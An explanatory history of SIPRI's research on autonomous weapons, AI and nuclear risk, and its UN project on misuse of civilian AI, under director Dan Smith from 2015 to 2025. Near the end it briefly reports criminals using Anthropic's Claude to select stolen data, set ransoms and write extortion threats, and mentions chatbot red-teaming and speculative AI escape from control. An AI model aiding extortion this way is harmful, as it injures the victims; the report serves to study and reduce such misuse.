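# Dan Smith and SIPRI's research on emerging military technology, 2015–2025

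## SIPRI and the director's job in 2015

Dan Smith, a British researcher on war and peace, directed the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) for two five-year terms, from 1 September 2015 to September 2025. SIPRI is an independent institute that studies armaments, disarmament and conflict. During Smith's tenure, its researchers produced a body of work on emerging military technology, the institute's heading for new technologies with military uses, such as artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous weapons, cyber operations and biotechnology. The institute's specialists wrote the technical studies, so Smith's share of the credit depends on what a SIPRI director has the power to decide and on what the institute was already doing when he arrived.

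SIPRI opened in 1966 after a decision by the Swedish parliament. It is a foundation under Swedish law, based in Solna, just outside Stockholm. SIPRI's *Statutes* define its purpose as scientific research on conflict and cooperation that adds to an understanding of how states can settle conflicts peacefully. Its researchers work from open sources and write for policymakers, other researchers, the media and the interested public, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's profile of the institute, *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute*. Most outsiders know SIPRI for its figures on arms and military spending and for the SIPRI Yearbook, its annual review of armaments, disarmament and international security. More than 1,600 media outlets covered its military expenditure data when they were released in April 2014, according to SIPRI's *Annual Report for 2014*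 (2015).

That report also gives the best picture of SIPRI's funding just before Smith arrived. The institute's income in 2014 was 53.9 million Swedish kronor, including a core grant of 24.4 million from the Swedish Government that SIPRI could spend as it saw fit. Nearly all the rest, 29.2 million, came as project grants: 12.5 million from Swedish government agencies, 5.9 million from the European Union and its governments, 3.1 million from the United Nations and other international organizations, 2.7 million from private research foundations, and most of what remained from other governments. Royalties and sales brought in almost nothing. The core grant and the Swedish agencies' project grants together made up a little over two thirds of the institute's income.

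More than half of SIPRI's income came from project grants, which pay for work that a funder has agreed to support, rather than from core funding. A director who wanted the institute to take up a new subject therefore needed to find a funder for it.

### What the director decides and what the board decides

Under SIPRI's statutes, the Governing Board decides "important matters" of activity, organization and finance, and the director decides everything else. The Swedish Government appoints the board's chair and members. After consulting the researchers and the staff unions, the board appoints the director for a term of up to five years, which it can renew once. The director also chairs the Research Staff Collegium, which brings the researchers together and prepares research questions for the board or the director to decide.

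The statutes do not define what counts as an important matter. SIPRI's *Rules of Procedure* (2024), which the board updated that December, near the end of Smith's time as director, are more specific. The board approves the general direction of research and is legally responsible for all of the institute's activities. The director keeps the research "topical and relevant" within that direction, raises money, recruits and manages staff, is responsible for publication and review, and speaks for SIPRI in public. The director also proposes new research activities and major changes to existing projects to the board. So the director would normally propose work on a subject like military AI, and the board could reject it.

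Staff below the director do much of the intellectual work. Three Directors of Studies each head a cluster of research programmes and draw up its research strategy. Programme directors run the individual programmes. A three-member editorial board, which includes the director, decides whether SIPRI will publish a manuscript, in consultation with the Director of Studies concerned. The director therefore helps decide whether a study is published, and may have raised the money for it, but need not have framed its questions or written any of it.

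These rules date from the end of Smith's tenure, and some details were different at the start. In its report for 2014, SIPRI counted the director among the board's eight members, whereas under the statutes as amended in February 2018 the director attends board meetings without a vote. The same report lists one annual board meeting for 2014, held over two days in May. A board that met so rarely could approve a direction but probably could not choose research topics in detail. In a notice welcoming the Norwegian politician Espen Barth Eide as a member, SIPRI wrote that the board "takes the strategic decisions" on the research agenda, but on a newer web page, *The Institute*, it wrote that the board "advises" on it. The statutes are binding, and they support the first description.

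When SIPRI announced Smith's successor, the board's chair, former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven, credited Smith with having "broadened the scope of SIPRI's research agenda" to include emerging technologies, among other subjects (SIPRI, 2025). Löfven knew the work at first hand, but his board had the power to approve or refuse the change, so he was partly praising the board too.

### The crisis of 2014 and Smith's appointment

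Smith was born in 1951 and studied English literature at Cambridge. He came to peace research through activism, as he told the Norwegian peace researcher Stein Tønnesson in an interview published in 2022. In June 1973, straight from university, he joined the small staff of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the British movement against nuclear weapons. He became its general secretary that autumn, at 22. He thought the campaign's leaflets appealed mainly to people who already agreed with them, so he had them replaced with fact sheets and briefings. He also wrote a monthly briefing for members of parliament. He left in January 1976 to do research full time.

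He then led two organizations that were both in trouble when he took over. At the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which he directed from 1993 to 2001, about two thirds of the income came from a single ministry's grant. When it became clear the grant would shrink, he and his colleagues asked every researcher to raise a large part of their own salary from outside. PRIO had nine researchers when he came, by his recollection, and more than thirty when he left. From 2003 to 2015 he was secretary general of International Alert, a London peacebuilding organization that had a deficit of several hundred thousand pounds a year when he arrived. He made some of the staff redundant in 2005, after which the organization grew from about 80 people to around 215. By 2015, Smith had shown that he could repair and enlarge an institution that depended on grants.

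SIPRI needed repair in 2015. Three years earlier, the board had given its incoming director, the German development economist Tilman Brück, a mandate to modernize the institute and bring development economics into its work. In a 2014 press statement, SIPRI (2014) announced that Brück and the board had agreed on his departure at the end of June, that the board's chairman, Göran Lennmarker, had resigned, and that an outside expert would review the whole institute. Board members warmly thanked Brück for overcoming "a severe financial crisis", and Brück said that he looked forward to having more time for research. Smith was blunter when he spoke to Tønnesson. He said that the director and the chairman had gone "by mutual agreement in order to bring the crisis to an end", that the structural weaknesses were still there, and that he had learned this only at his job interview.

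The accounts support what Smith said about SIPRI's weaknesses. SIPRI lost about 1.6 million kronor in 2013 and 0.8 million in 2014, closed its North American office, and was still negotiating with the unions over researchers on fixed-term contracts. But the loss was shrinking, and the interim director, Ian Anthony, wrote in the annual report that the quarterly results gave grounds for optimism. Neither Smith nor the board explained what the quarrel within SIPRI's leadership had been about.

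Smith applied to be SIPRI's director almost by chance. In the summer of 2014 his wife, who is Swedish, suggested leaving London, and Stockholm came up. He looked at SIPRI's work, saw that it had only an acting director, and found that applications closed at the end of that week. He wrote his letter in a hotel in Beirut and sent it about half an hour before the deadline. He was interviewed in January 2015 and got the job within a few weeks.

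Smith had seen the post advertised once before and had not been interested. He told Tønnesson that he changed his mind because SIPRI had begun to work on peace and development while keeping up its traditional research on arms, a balance he found "intriguing". He had been impressed by an event he attended in the spring of 2014, the forerunner of what is now the Stockholm Forum on Peace and Development. Brück, Smith's predecessor, had set up that forum during his troubled directorship.

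Smith did not mention technology when he explained why he took the job. He was speaking during the COVID-19 pandemic, some five years after he started, and people's memories of their own motives are unreliable. But SIPRI's researchers had by then published a good deal on autonomous weapons and nuclear risk, so he could easily have presented this work as his plan from the outset. His SIPRI biography also omits weapons technology from the list of his subjects, which includes nationalism, armed conflict, the ethics of intervention and the link between climate change and insecurity. He was familiar with arms control from his years in the anti-nuclear movement and his early research on defence policy, but he was not a specialist in software or robotics.

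Smith arrived with a firm view of what research is for. He said he had always tried to unite "the two halves of my personality, research and policymaking". He thought that long scholarly reports were useful as background, but that officials were usually persuaded by a conversation and a two-page note in plain English, with recommendations clearly based on evidence. He had found at PRIO that academic researchers can be slow to take up a new topic, and he thought that doing so was "much easier" in the policy research done at SIPRI. Such an institute was well suited to a subject that diplomats had only just begun to discuss and on which few of them had technical advice.

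### Autonomous weapons at SIPRI before September 2015

Autonomous weapons were such a subject. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A drone whose pilot chooses each target remotely falls outside the definition, however advanced the aircraft. Heyns (2013) presented nearly the same definition to the UN Human Rights Council in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* and called for national moratoria. In November 2013, the 117 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to take up the matter, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. The CCW is a 1981 UN treaty that bans or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its members held the first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons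 in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, with outside experts and campaigners attending.

*Humanitarian arms control*, Boulanin and Grip's section of the SIPRI Yearbook for 2015, describes how states disagreed about what counts as an autonomous system. France defined it as one that needs no human supervision. Sweden replied that automation lies on a continuum, so any threshold is hard to fix. The UN's disarmament research institute suggested focusing on the functions that worry people, above all selecting targets and deciding to use force, rather than on levels of technology. Austria, Germany and Sweden held that it is ethically unacceptable to leave a decision to kill to a machine, while the Czech Republic answered that machines that outperform people in combat might reduce the number of deaths. Everyone accepted that the weapons must comply with the laws of war. Germany considered it an open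 question whether the programmer, the producer, the commander or someone else would be responsible for an unlawful attack, but Sweden had no doubt that the state would be. Germany also asked for more discussion of the Article 36 review, the legal check of new weapons that an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires of states.

Austria proposed a moratorium on testing and development. Spain called this premature without an agreed scope, and France opposed it because a freeze would hold back civilian uses of the same technology. Israel and the United States, both advanced producers, did not comment on the proposal. At the follow-up meeting in November 2014, most of the delegations that spoke wanted to continue the talks, though Russia doubted that this was wise, and the states parties agreed to five more days in April 2015. Vincent Boulanin and Lina Grip did not expect the talks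 to produce a treaty or legal measure that year.

SIPRI had been writing about autonomous weapons since before the Geneva meeting. Its Yearbook for 2014 included a section by Ian Anthony and Chris Holland, "The governance of autonomous weapons", in the chapter *Conventional arms control and military confidence building* by Anthony, Grip and Holland. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organizations that want a ban, lists the section as SIPRI's first publication on fully autonomous weapons. The section reviewed the technology and the debate, and concluded that countries must make sure the law keeps pace, including by responding to calls for a moratorium or a ban. Anthony became SIPRI's interim director in mid-2014 and was Smith's immediate predecessor.

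This was still a modest start. Both Yearbook texts are surveys within longer chapters on conventional arms control. In the annual report for 2014, Anthony described several programmes, old and new, but mentioned none on autonomous weapons or AI, although someone at SIPRI was working on the subject.

Boulanin had joined SIPRI in 2014. According to the European Science-Media Hub's *Scientist* profile, he completed his doctorate in Paris that October with a dissertation on how European arms companies had moved into the security business, and at SIPRI he worked on autonomous weapons and cyber-security technologies. By 2019 he was leading the institute's research on emerging military and security technologies, and he later became director of its Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme. Sibylle Bauer, the Director of Studies for Armament and Disarmament, ranks above him and held that post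 by 2019. Her cluster includes emerging technologies, arms control, export controls and the databases on arms and military spending. Under the rules of procedure, she draws up the cluster's research strategy.

Boulanin was interested in the subject before Smith became director. He told the journalist Andy Extance in *A scientist's opinion* (2019) that he began following the UN debate in 2014 and noticed how many "myths and misconceptions" about AI and robotics were circulating in it.

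## Research on autonomous weapons and nuclear risk, 2015–2020

Four weeks after Smith took office, SIPRI held a seminar in Stockholm on the legal review of weapons with autonomous functions. The German Federal Foreign Office paid for it. France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States took part, on the condition that nobody would reveal who had said what. Smith probably had little to do with planning the seminar. SIPRI had already co-hosted a public lecture in May on whether such weapons need new law (Swedish Defence University, International Law Centre, 2015).

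### Why an unpredictable weapon is hard to review

Boulanin's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (2015) came out of the seminar. The duty to review covers weapons that a state buys as well as those it develops, and reviewers must determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers usually start by checking whether a treaty or customary rule already bans or restricts the weapon. If none does, they apply the general rules of war, which prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, or do severe and lasting damage to the environment. They judge the weapon by its normal or expected use, so they may approve it for use at sea but not in a town.

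When a weapon selects its own targets, whether a soldier can use it lawfully depends largely on how well its software works. A legal reviewer therefore has to find out how the software will behave where the army intends to use it. For a rifle, the reviewer mainly needs to know what the bullet does, because the soldier chooses the target.

Boulanin explained why it is difficult to test how an autonomous weapon will behave. Programmers base the software on a simplified model of the world, and if the model leaves out something that happens in battle, the weapon may react in a way that nobody foresaw. The risk grows with the complexity of the weapon and its surroundings. Engineers have to test the sensors and the software, which may run to millions of lines of code, separately and then together. If the weapon relies on satellites or ground radar, they may also need to test what happens when those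 fail. Boulanin cited a report by the US Air Force's chief scientist, who had concluded that engineers could build highly autonomous systems but had no suitable way to certify most of them for use.

Testing can show how often a weapon recognizes the correct target, but someone must still decide whether that is often enough. Boulanin thought that no general rule could settle whether 80 per cent of the time, for example, is enough, because that depends on the target, the weapon's expected effect and the environment.

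Boulanin found that Article 36, which several governments had cited in the UN talks as an existing safeguard, was a weak one. Of the 174 states that had joined the protocol, only 12 to 15 were known to have any procedure for reviewing weapons. Sweden had had one since 1974 and carried out two or three reviews a year. Germany's review group could only make recommendations. No international body checks the results, and states are reluctant to share test data that might expose secrets or make them liable. Boulanin therefore proposed only that states should tell one another how their procedures work, start reviews early in a weapon's development, and give their military lawyers some technical training. According to SIPRI's announcement, it launched the paper at the UN in Geneva on the day that the CCW's members were due to decide about further talks.

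SIPRI held a larger conference on the subject in September 2017. That December it published the conclusions as *Article 36 Reviews* (2017), along with a compendium on the reviews, SIPRI (2017). Both publications covered emerging technologies more broadly than the first paper.

### Mapping autonomy in existing weapons

SIPRI published its most detailed study of autonomous weapons, Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2017. Boulanin led the project, and Verbruggen joined SIPRI in April 2016 as the project's research assistant. The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland funded it. The study's intended readers were diplomats at the CCW, where a new Group of Governmental Experts first met the month it was published. SIPRI had already given them an introduction to the basic concepts, *A Primer on Autonomy*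 (2016).

The diplomats still had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The American definition matched the one Heyns had given the UN in 2013, and some weapons in service met it. In 2011 the British defence ministry had reserved the word "autonomous" for systems with a human level of understanding, so by its definition no autonomous weapons existed. Boulanin and Verbruggen avoided the problem by studying individual functions, as the UN's disarmament research institute had suggested. A drone may navigate by itself while a person chooses every target, so a single grade for the whole aircraft's autonomy makes little sense. Targeting also raises far more legal and ethical worries than navigation does, and the degree of human control can change during a mission.

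SIPRI researchers built a dataset of military systems with at least one autonomous function in mobility, targeting, intelligence, cooperation with other systems or troops, or monitoring of the system's own condition. It covered twelve major arms-producing countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The information came from industry guides, company websites, news reports, scientific articles, interviews and YouTube videos. The researchers tried to find three independent sources for each system and used a colour code to show how reliable the information was. They left out most guided missiles and torpedoes, which would have needed a separate study.

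In April 2017 the dataset held 381 systems. Of these, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed, and for 11 it was unclear. Autonomy was most common in movement, with 277 systems able to direct their own motion in some way, though often they just followed coordinates a person had entered.

Autonomy supported some part of the targeting process in 154 systems:

| Use of autonomy in targeting | Systems |
|---|---|
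| Helps a human operator, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Helps an operator, but public sources leave it unclear whether the system can also attack by itself | 31 |
| Can attack without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
| Passes on target information from a system not known to be armed | 24 |

Forty-nine systems in the dataset, about one in eight, could engage targets without human intervention. Most of them protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles when people would be too slow to respond. The count is based on what the systems can do, and armies may seldom use this mode. It is not an estimate of the world total, because the dataset was not meant to be comprehensive and would not include secret projects.

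The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles, uses simple rules to identify targets. When its radar detects an object, the control system checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a set minimum and maximum. An airliner whose path will miss the ship, for example, fails the second test. If several objects pass all three, guns of this type generally fire first at the one that poses the most immediate threat. A commander decides when to switch the system on, and an operator can stop an attack.

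None of the three tests identifies the object. A friendly aircraft flying straight at the ship at the right speed could pass them all, and few guns of this kind have equipment for identifying friendly aircraft. Most governments accept the Phalanx largely because of where and how navies use it. Boulanin and Verbruggen also warned against relying too much on the operator. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Its combat system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and using a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress, believed they were under attack.

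Loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle over an area and dive into a target, were the only offensive weapons known to be able to find and attack targets autonomously. The researchers identified four models in operation with this ability, all Israeli, and their autonomous mode seemed to be reserved for attacks on air defences such as radars. American, British and German projects of the same type had never got beyond development, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because autonomous targeting was controversial. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times.

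In 2017, most target-recognition software could recognize only large objects such as tanks, ships or radars, by matching them against stored signatures, and it did worse in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Robotic sentry guns could detect people but could not tell soldiers from civilians. Machine learning had the potential to improve recognition, but its use was still experimental because good training data were scarce and engineers could not reliably predict how a trained system would respond to unfamiliar input. Boulanin had described this problem of unpredictability in 2015, and machine learning made it worse.

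Boulanin and Verbruggen advised the CCW to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of a class of autonomous weapons, and to consider how autonomy changes human control instead of waiting for "full" autonomy. This made the talks more concrete, but it creates a problem for those who want a treaty, because a ban must define what it prohibits and a list of functions does not show where to set the limit. The researchers suggested that diplomats look for the limit by taking specific cases and asking when a weapon that seems acceptable today would become unacceptable, for instance if it circled for longer or over a more populated area.

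### Three ways to keep control

SIPRI took up that question with the International Committee of the Red Cross in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (June 2020). The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium lists the report's authors as Boulanin, Neil Davison, Netta Goussac and Moa Peldán Carlsson. They started from the fact that someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, and set out three kinds of control that can reduce this uncertainty.

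Controls on the weapon limit the types of target it may attack, how long it operates and how far it can go. Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon, for example through exclusion zones or warnings, or confine its use to places without civilians. Human supervision allows an operator to monitor the weapon and step in.

The Phalanx relies on all three controls. It fires only at targets within set speed limits, the sea around a warship is usually fairly empty, and an operator can abort. If a navy moved the same gun to a harbour next to an airport, the second control would largely disappear and the other two would have to make up for it. Because the right combination depends on the circumstances, the text is a useful guide for commanders but difficult to turn into a treaty. The controls do make the problem of review manageable again, because reviewers have much less to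 predict when a weapon has few permitted targets, a short running time and a known setting.

### Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons

In 2018 SIPRI's researchers began studying how the same technologies could affect strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or race for new arms. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation, funded the project for two years. According to SIPRI's page on the final report, the institute held regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, and another workshop in New York.

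SIPRI first published three regional volumes of essays. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (May 2019) covered the Euro-Atlantic region, and its 14 contributors included Boulanin, Amadae, Avin and officials from the UN's disarmament office. Lora Saalman edited the volume on East Asia, published that October, and Petr Topychkanov edited the one on South Asia, published in April 2020. The regional approach made sense because nuclear risk in South Asia involves different rivals, distances and arsenals from those of the United States and Russia.

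In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) concluded that AI could enter nuclear forces at three main points.

In early warning, software could sort through satellite and radar data faster than analysts can and perhaps notice signs of an attack that people would miss, but it could also raise a false alarm. In command and control, it could help leaders assess a situation and choose a response. The extreme case is full automation of a launch. A partial precedent is Perimetr, the Soviet system also known as the Dead Hand, which was designed to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the leadership. In delivery, autonomy could help missiles or uncrewed vehicles navigate without a link to an operator.

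Better early warning might reassure a government that it would see an attack coming. But a rival's progress can cause alarm before anyone has deployed anything. A government that believes its opponent will soon be able to find and destroy its missiles has a reason to build more of them or to plan to launch them sooner. Boulanin and colleagues found that every nuclear-armed state had made military AI a priority. They considered hasty adoption the greater danger, because a system that fails or that people misuse could turn a crisis into a nuclear war by accident.

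Boulanin said in SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk* that any answer to when and how states would adopt AI could "only be speculative", because they were not open about their plans. Saalman thought AI was unlikely to trigger nuclear use by itself, and put more weight on political tensions and misread signals. The report recommended that nuclear-armed states be more open about their AI programmes, work together on AI safety problems, explore AI as a tool for arms control, and agree on concrete limits to its use in nuclear forces. The last proposal is the most demanding, because states would have to disclose something about their most secret systems before anyone could check compliance.

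SIPRI's *Bio Plus X* (2019), by Kolja Brockmann, Sibylle Bauer and Boulanin, examined how 3D printing, AI and robotics could make biological weapons easier to develop or produce. It is part of SIPRI's work on what it calls technology convergence, the interaction of newer technologies with one another and with older ones. Much of the relevant technology is civilian, as Boulanin and Verbruggen had already found for autonomy. By November 2020, SIPRI had published a first report on responsible AI research.

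### What SIPRI's later papers changed

SIPRI's researchers returned to both subjects near the end of Smith's directorship, and some of the findings they had treated as reassuring now looked less so. In 2017, 50 of the targeting systems in the dataset left the decision to attack to a person. But Boulanin had warned in 2015 of automation bias, the tendency of operators to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. A person who formally makes the decision may therefore add little to it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, funded by the Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compared how people interact with each kind of system and how each can lead to harm. They also discussed options for governments, including a separate international process on decision support.

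In SIPRI's *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), funded by the German foreign office, Vladislav Chernavskikh again identified early warning and command and control as areas where AI might matter, but stressed technical and logistical obstacles that could slow its adoption. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) turned to AI outside nuclear forces in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, funded by Carnegie. They argued that it can shorten decision time in a crisis, that an unexplained recommendation can push a leader towards acting, and that autonomous conventional weapons might threaten an opponent's ability to retaliate. SIPRI (2019) had already included non-nuclear operations in its survey, but they had now become a central concern. An agreement that covers only nuclear command systems would not address these risks.

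Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, found no dedicated framework for governing the problem and wanted states to go beyond the "human in the loop" formula. In October 2025, just after Smith left, SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* reported that states generally agreed on human control of nuclear decisions but not on what it meant. The concrete limits proposed in 2020 were still not in place.

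Researchers still disagree about whether AI raises nuclear risk. The American political scientist Michael Horowitz, who had contributed to SIPRI's 2019 volume, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that both sides may be right at different times. The effect of a given use of AI depends on how mature it is and how much confidence people have in it, and officials who know the risks may become more cautious. His argument is closer to SIPRI's warning against adopting the technology too early than to a general claim that AI is destabilizing.

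### Smith's part in the work

Smith wrote none of these studies. The mapping study has no preface, its authors took sole responsibility for its contents, and his name appears only in the standard list of the institute's officers. The 2020 nuclear report has a one-page preface, but such prefaces normally commend a study without showing who designed it.

Smith's letters in SIPRI's annual reviews are better evidence. In the *Annual Review 2017* (2018), he wrote that the institute had "reinforced" its teams on climate security, emerging technologies and nuclear weapons that year, and that emerging military technologies were eroding the safeguards of peace. This letter is direct evidence that research on emerging military technology gained resources while he was in charge, though the scale was small. SIPRI had 36 full-time researchers in all, and Verbruggen left in the month that her study appeared.

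A year later, in SIPRI's *Annual Review 2018* (2019), Smith listed work on new technologies first among three examples of the institute's role, ahead of food security and the Sahel. SIPRI also made emerging technologies the theme of its Stockholm Security Conference that September, which drew more than 200 people, and held a discussion of them at the Munich Security Conference. Technology was one of several priorities for Smith, alongside nuclear weapons, armed conflict and climate change.

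SIPRI's income from grants other than its core grant grew faster than its staff, rising from 33.5 million kronor in 2016 to 56.2 million in 2018, almost twice the 2014 figure. The published accounts do not break this down by subject, so the share that went to technology is unknown. Raising funds was part of Smith's job as director, but the researchers had their own contacts in the foreign ministries, and Germany was already paying for Boulanin's work in Smith's first month.

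## Work with the UN on the misuse of civilian AI, 2020–2025

SIPRI had addressed most of its advice on military AI to governments, which buy and review weapons and command nuclear forces. But much of the technology begins in universities and civilian companies, whose engineers seldom think about arms control. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards (2020) asked how arms control specialists could engage these engineers, and proposed responsible innovation, the practice of looking for and reducing a technology's possible harms during research and design. The UN Secretary-General had already recommended it in 2018 as a way for academia, companies and governments to handle the risks of new technologies.

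Export controls cover this kind of work poorly. Suppose a university robotics group writes an algorithm that lets drones fly as a swarm, and posts it on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The group's government can require a licence for exporting a military drone. But as SIPRI explained in a 2026 text on AI and export controls, basic scientific research and information in the public domain are generally exempt. Governments also have catch-all rules for technology that is on no control list, but these apply only if it is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military use in a country under a UN arms embargo, and someone who downloads code from a public site does not have to say what it is for.

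The European External Action Service warned in *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security* (2022), the plan for SIPRI's later project with the UN, that existing arms control and diplomacy might not be enough. Algorithms and data are intangible and change quickly, private companies lead the research and guard their code, and people with the skill to repurpose it live all over the world.

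Boulanin and his co-authors did not want to abandon export controls, however. They recommended that arms control specialists engage universities and companies through existing initiatives on responsible AI and through the compliance systems that exporters already run to stay within the law. This was practical because compliance offices already have staff who check who will use a product and for what. The 2020 report was about the military use of AI, while the project that followed dealt with the misuse of civilian AI by anyone, including criminals, terrorists and propagandists.

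### The European Union's grant

The European Union paid for that project through Decision (CFSP) 2022/2269 of 18 November 2022, which set a budget of 1,782,285.71 euros over 36 months (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project*, 2022). The project aimed to get the civilian AI community more involved in reducing the risk that "irresponsible actors" would divert and misuse its work. It was meant to teach developers how their decisions about designing and releasing a system affect that risk, and to put them in touch with the diplomats and officials who work on disarmament.

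The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) was to carry out the project, "supported by" SIPRI, and the European Commission's funding agreement was with UNODA, so SIPRI was formally the junior partner. The two had to report jointly to the EU every quarter. The Council specified that the project was not intended to establish new standards, principles or regulation, and was not to enter areas that belong to the member states.

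The focus on students came partly from UNODA, which had already run small pilot activities with science and engineering students. According to the European External Action Service, earlier work by both organizations had identified such students as central to any effective effort. Students have no product to defend, and they may keep habits they learn early through many jobs, though it takes years to find out whether they do.

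### Dialogues, workshops and a handbook

SIPRI and UNODA launched the project in April 2023. In SIPRI's announcement, Boulanin said that AI developers understand the technology best and so "can serve as a first line of defence". Charles Ovink, the political affairs officer responsible for the project at UNODA, said the priority was the next generation of AI practitioners. An advisory board, mostly professors of robotics and computer science, gave guidance but could not make decisions.

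On 13 and 14 September 2023, fifteen experts from industry, academia, civil society and government met online for the first dialogue. According to SIPRI, they mapped ways people could misuse civilian AI and discussed how aware its developers were of the danger. The organizers then started a podcast, *Responsible AI for Peace*, and also published a series of blog posts. A public dialogue in May 2024 was about what AI developers could learn from the biotechnology industry, which has dealt with the risk of misuse for longer.

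UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025) gives the details of the student workshops, each of which lasted two days:

| Place | Date | Students | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malmö | November 2023 | 24 | 17 |
| Tallinn | February 2024 | 18 | 13 |
| Lisbon | June 2024 | 18 | 11 |

A fourth workshop was due in Brussels in November 2024. Applicants were master's and doctoral students in AI, robotics and related subjects, and they needed no knowledge of ethics or security. The project paid for participants' travel. At the workshops, they heard talks, answered live polls and worked through scenarios in red and blue teams. In exercises of this kind, a red team looks for ways to misuse a technology and a blue team tries to prevent it.

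SIPRI and UNODA also met teachers at a roundtable in Lisbon in June 2024 to discuss how to fit peace and security into the training of AI students. In May 2025 they met researchers, teachers and students for a day at New York University to discuss what to include in courses, and for a second day at UN headquarters with officials and diplomats.

The main teaching product was UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security*, by Boulanin, Ovink and Jules Palayer, a SIPRI researcher. It came out on 31 July 2025, a month before Smith's last day. The handbook explains how decisions about developing and releasing AI can raise or lower the risk of misuse, and how to assess and reduce that risk. It includes classroom activities, and readers can also work through it on their own.

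The project reached poorer parts of the world less well than its planners had hoped. They had wanted to pair European universities with others in Latin America, North America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The workshops took place in Europe and New York, and Egypt was the only African country that UNODA named for the first three. In October 2025 UNODA asked for three more months, partly because participants from the Global South were finding it harder to get visas. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539* (2025) extended the project to 31 March 2026 at no extra cost, so that UNODA could hold an activity in one of those regions.

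### From a camera drone to a weapon

Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) synthesized the work in SIPRI's *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, published that November. They sorted the risks by how the harm occurs. Misuse occurs when someone deliberately uses a technology in a way its makers did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. Accidental harm comes from the intended use, because the system fails or because it works but has side effects. Structural harm comes from the spread of AI through society, for instance if it shifts power between states or makes people too dependent on machines.

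The camera drone is their clearest example of misuse. Manufacturers add AI features that let drones fly themselves and keep a moving person or object in view. These features are useful to farmers and photographers, but soldiers can also use them to follow a target. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, says it opposes any weaponization of its products, yet armed forces and other groups have used them on a massive scale, above all in Ukraine, without needing DJI's consent or a new invention.

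The authors acknowledge that people have always put civilian goods to violent use. The terrorist group ISIS, for example, often used Toyota pick-up trucks. AI adds to the problem mainly by replacing skill and labour. In August 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to choose which data to steal, set ransom amounts and write the threats. Without it, they would have needed technical expertise and more people.

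The war in Ukraine also shows a problem with defining misuse by what a technology's makers want. By that definition, a Ukrainian soldier who arms a DJI drone against invading troops misuses it just as a terrorist would. Several European governments became less worried about such uses once they saw how much modified commercial technology helped Ukraine defend itself. The European Commission has proposed letting its next research programme, which would start in 2028, fund projects with both civilian and military uses. Developers who want to prevent misuse therefore have to decide which military uses they object to, and the EU, which funded the project, no longer gives them a clear signal.

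Experts in the dialogues were most concerned about political misuse, such as a faked recording that spread just before Slovakia's 2023 election. They agreed that people would misuse AI but disagreed about how bad the results would be. AI researchers tended to stress what a new model could do, while biosecurity experts pointed out that an attacker also needs money and practical skill. The experts were more divided over accidental and structural risks, including the possibility that very capable AI systems could escape human control. In its final report, SIPRI treats that scenario as speculative and highly contested.

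### What a developer should do

In responsible innovation, developers list the ways their work could cause harm, estimate how likely and serious each is, and change the design or the release accordingly. A drone maker could program its aircraft to stay out of sensitive areas, or refuse software updates to customers who break its rules. Boston Dynamics, which makes four-legged robots, developed ways to detect when someone has mounted a weapon on one or is firing it.

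A company with a chatbot can have biologists or security specialists write questions that test the model for dangerous knowledge. It can also hire people to try to get harmful answers out of the chatbot, then add filters and watch for suspicious use. Academics can describe the general logic of an experiment without the details, as researchers did after showing that AI for drug discovery could also design toxic molecules. The robotics group with the swarm algorithm could release a less capable version.

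None of these measures works perfectly. OpenAI's testers had expected people to use its early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 for malicious software and misleading political content, but users instead sought racist role-play and advertisements for a dubious medical product. Strict filters also block harmless requests. Large companies told SIPRI that their measures had still allowed them to detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse. They had an interest in saying so, and they shared few technical details because, they said, these could help an attacker.

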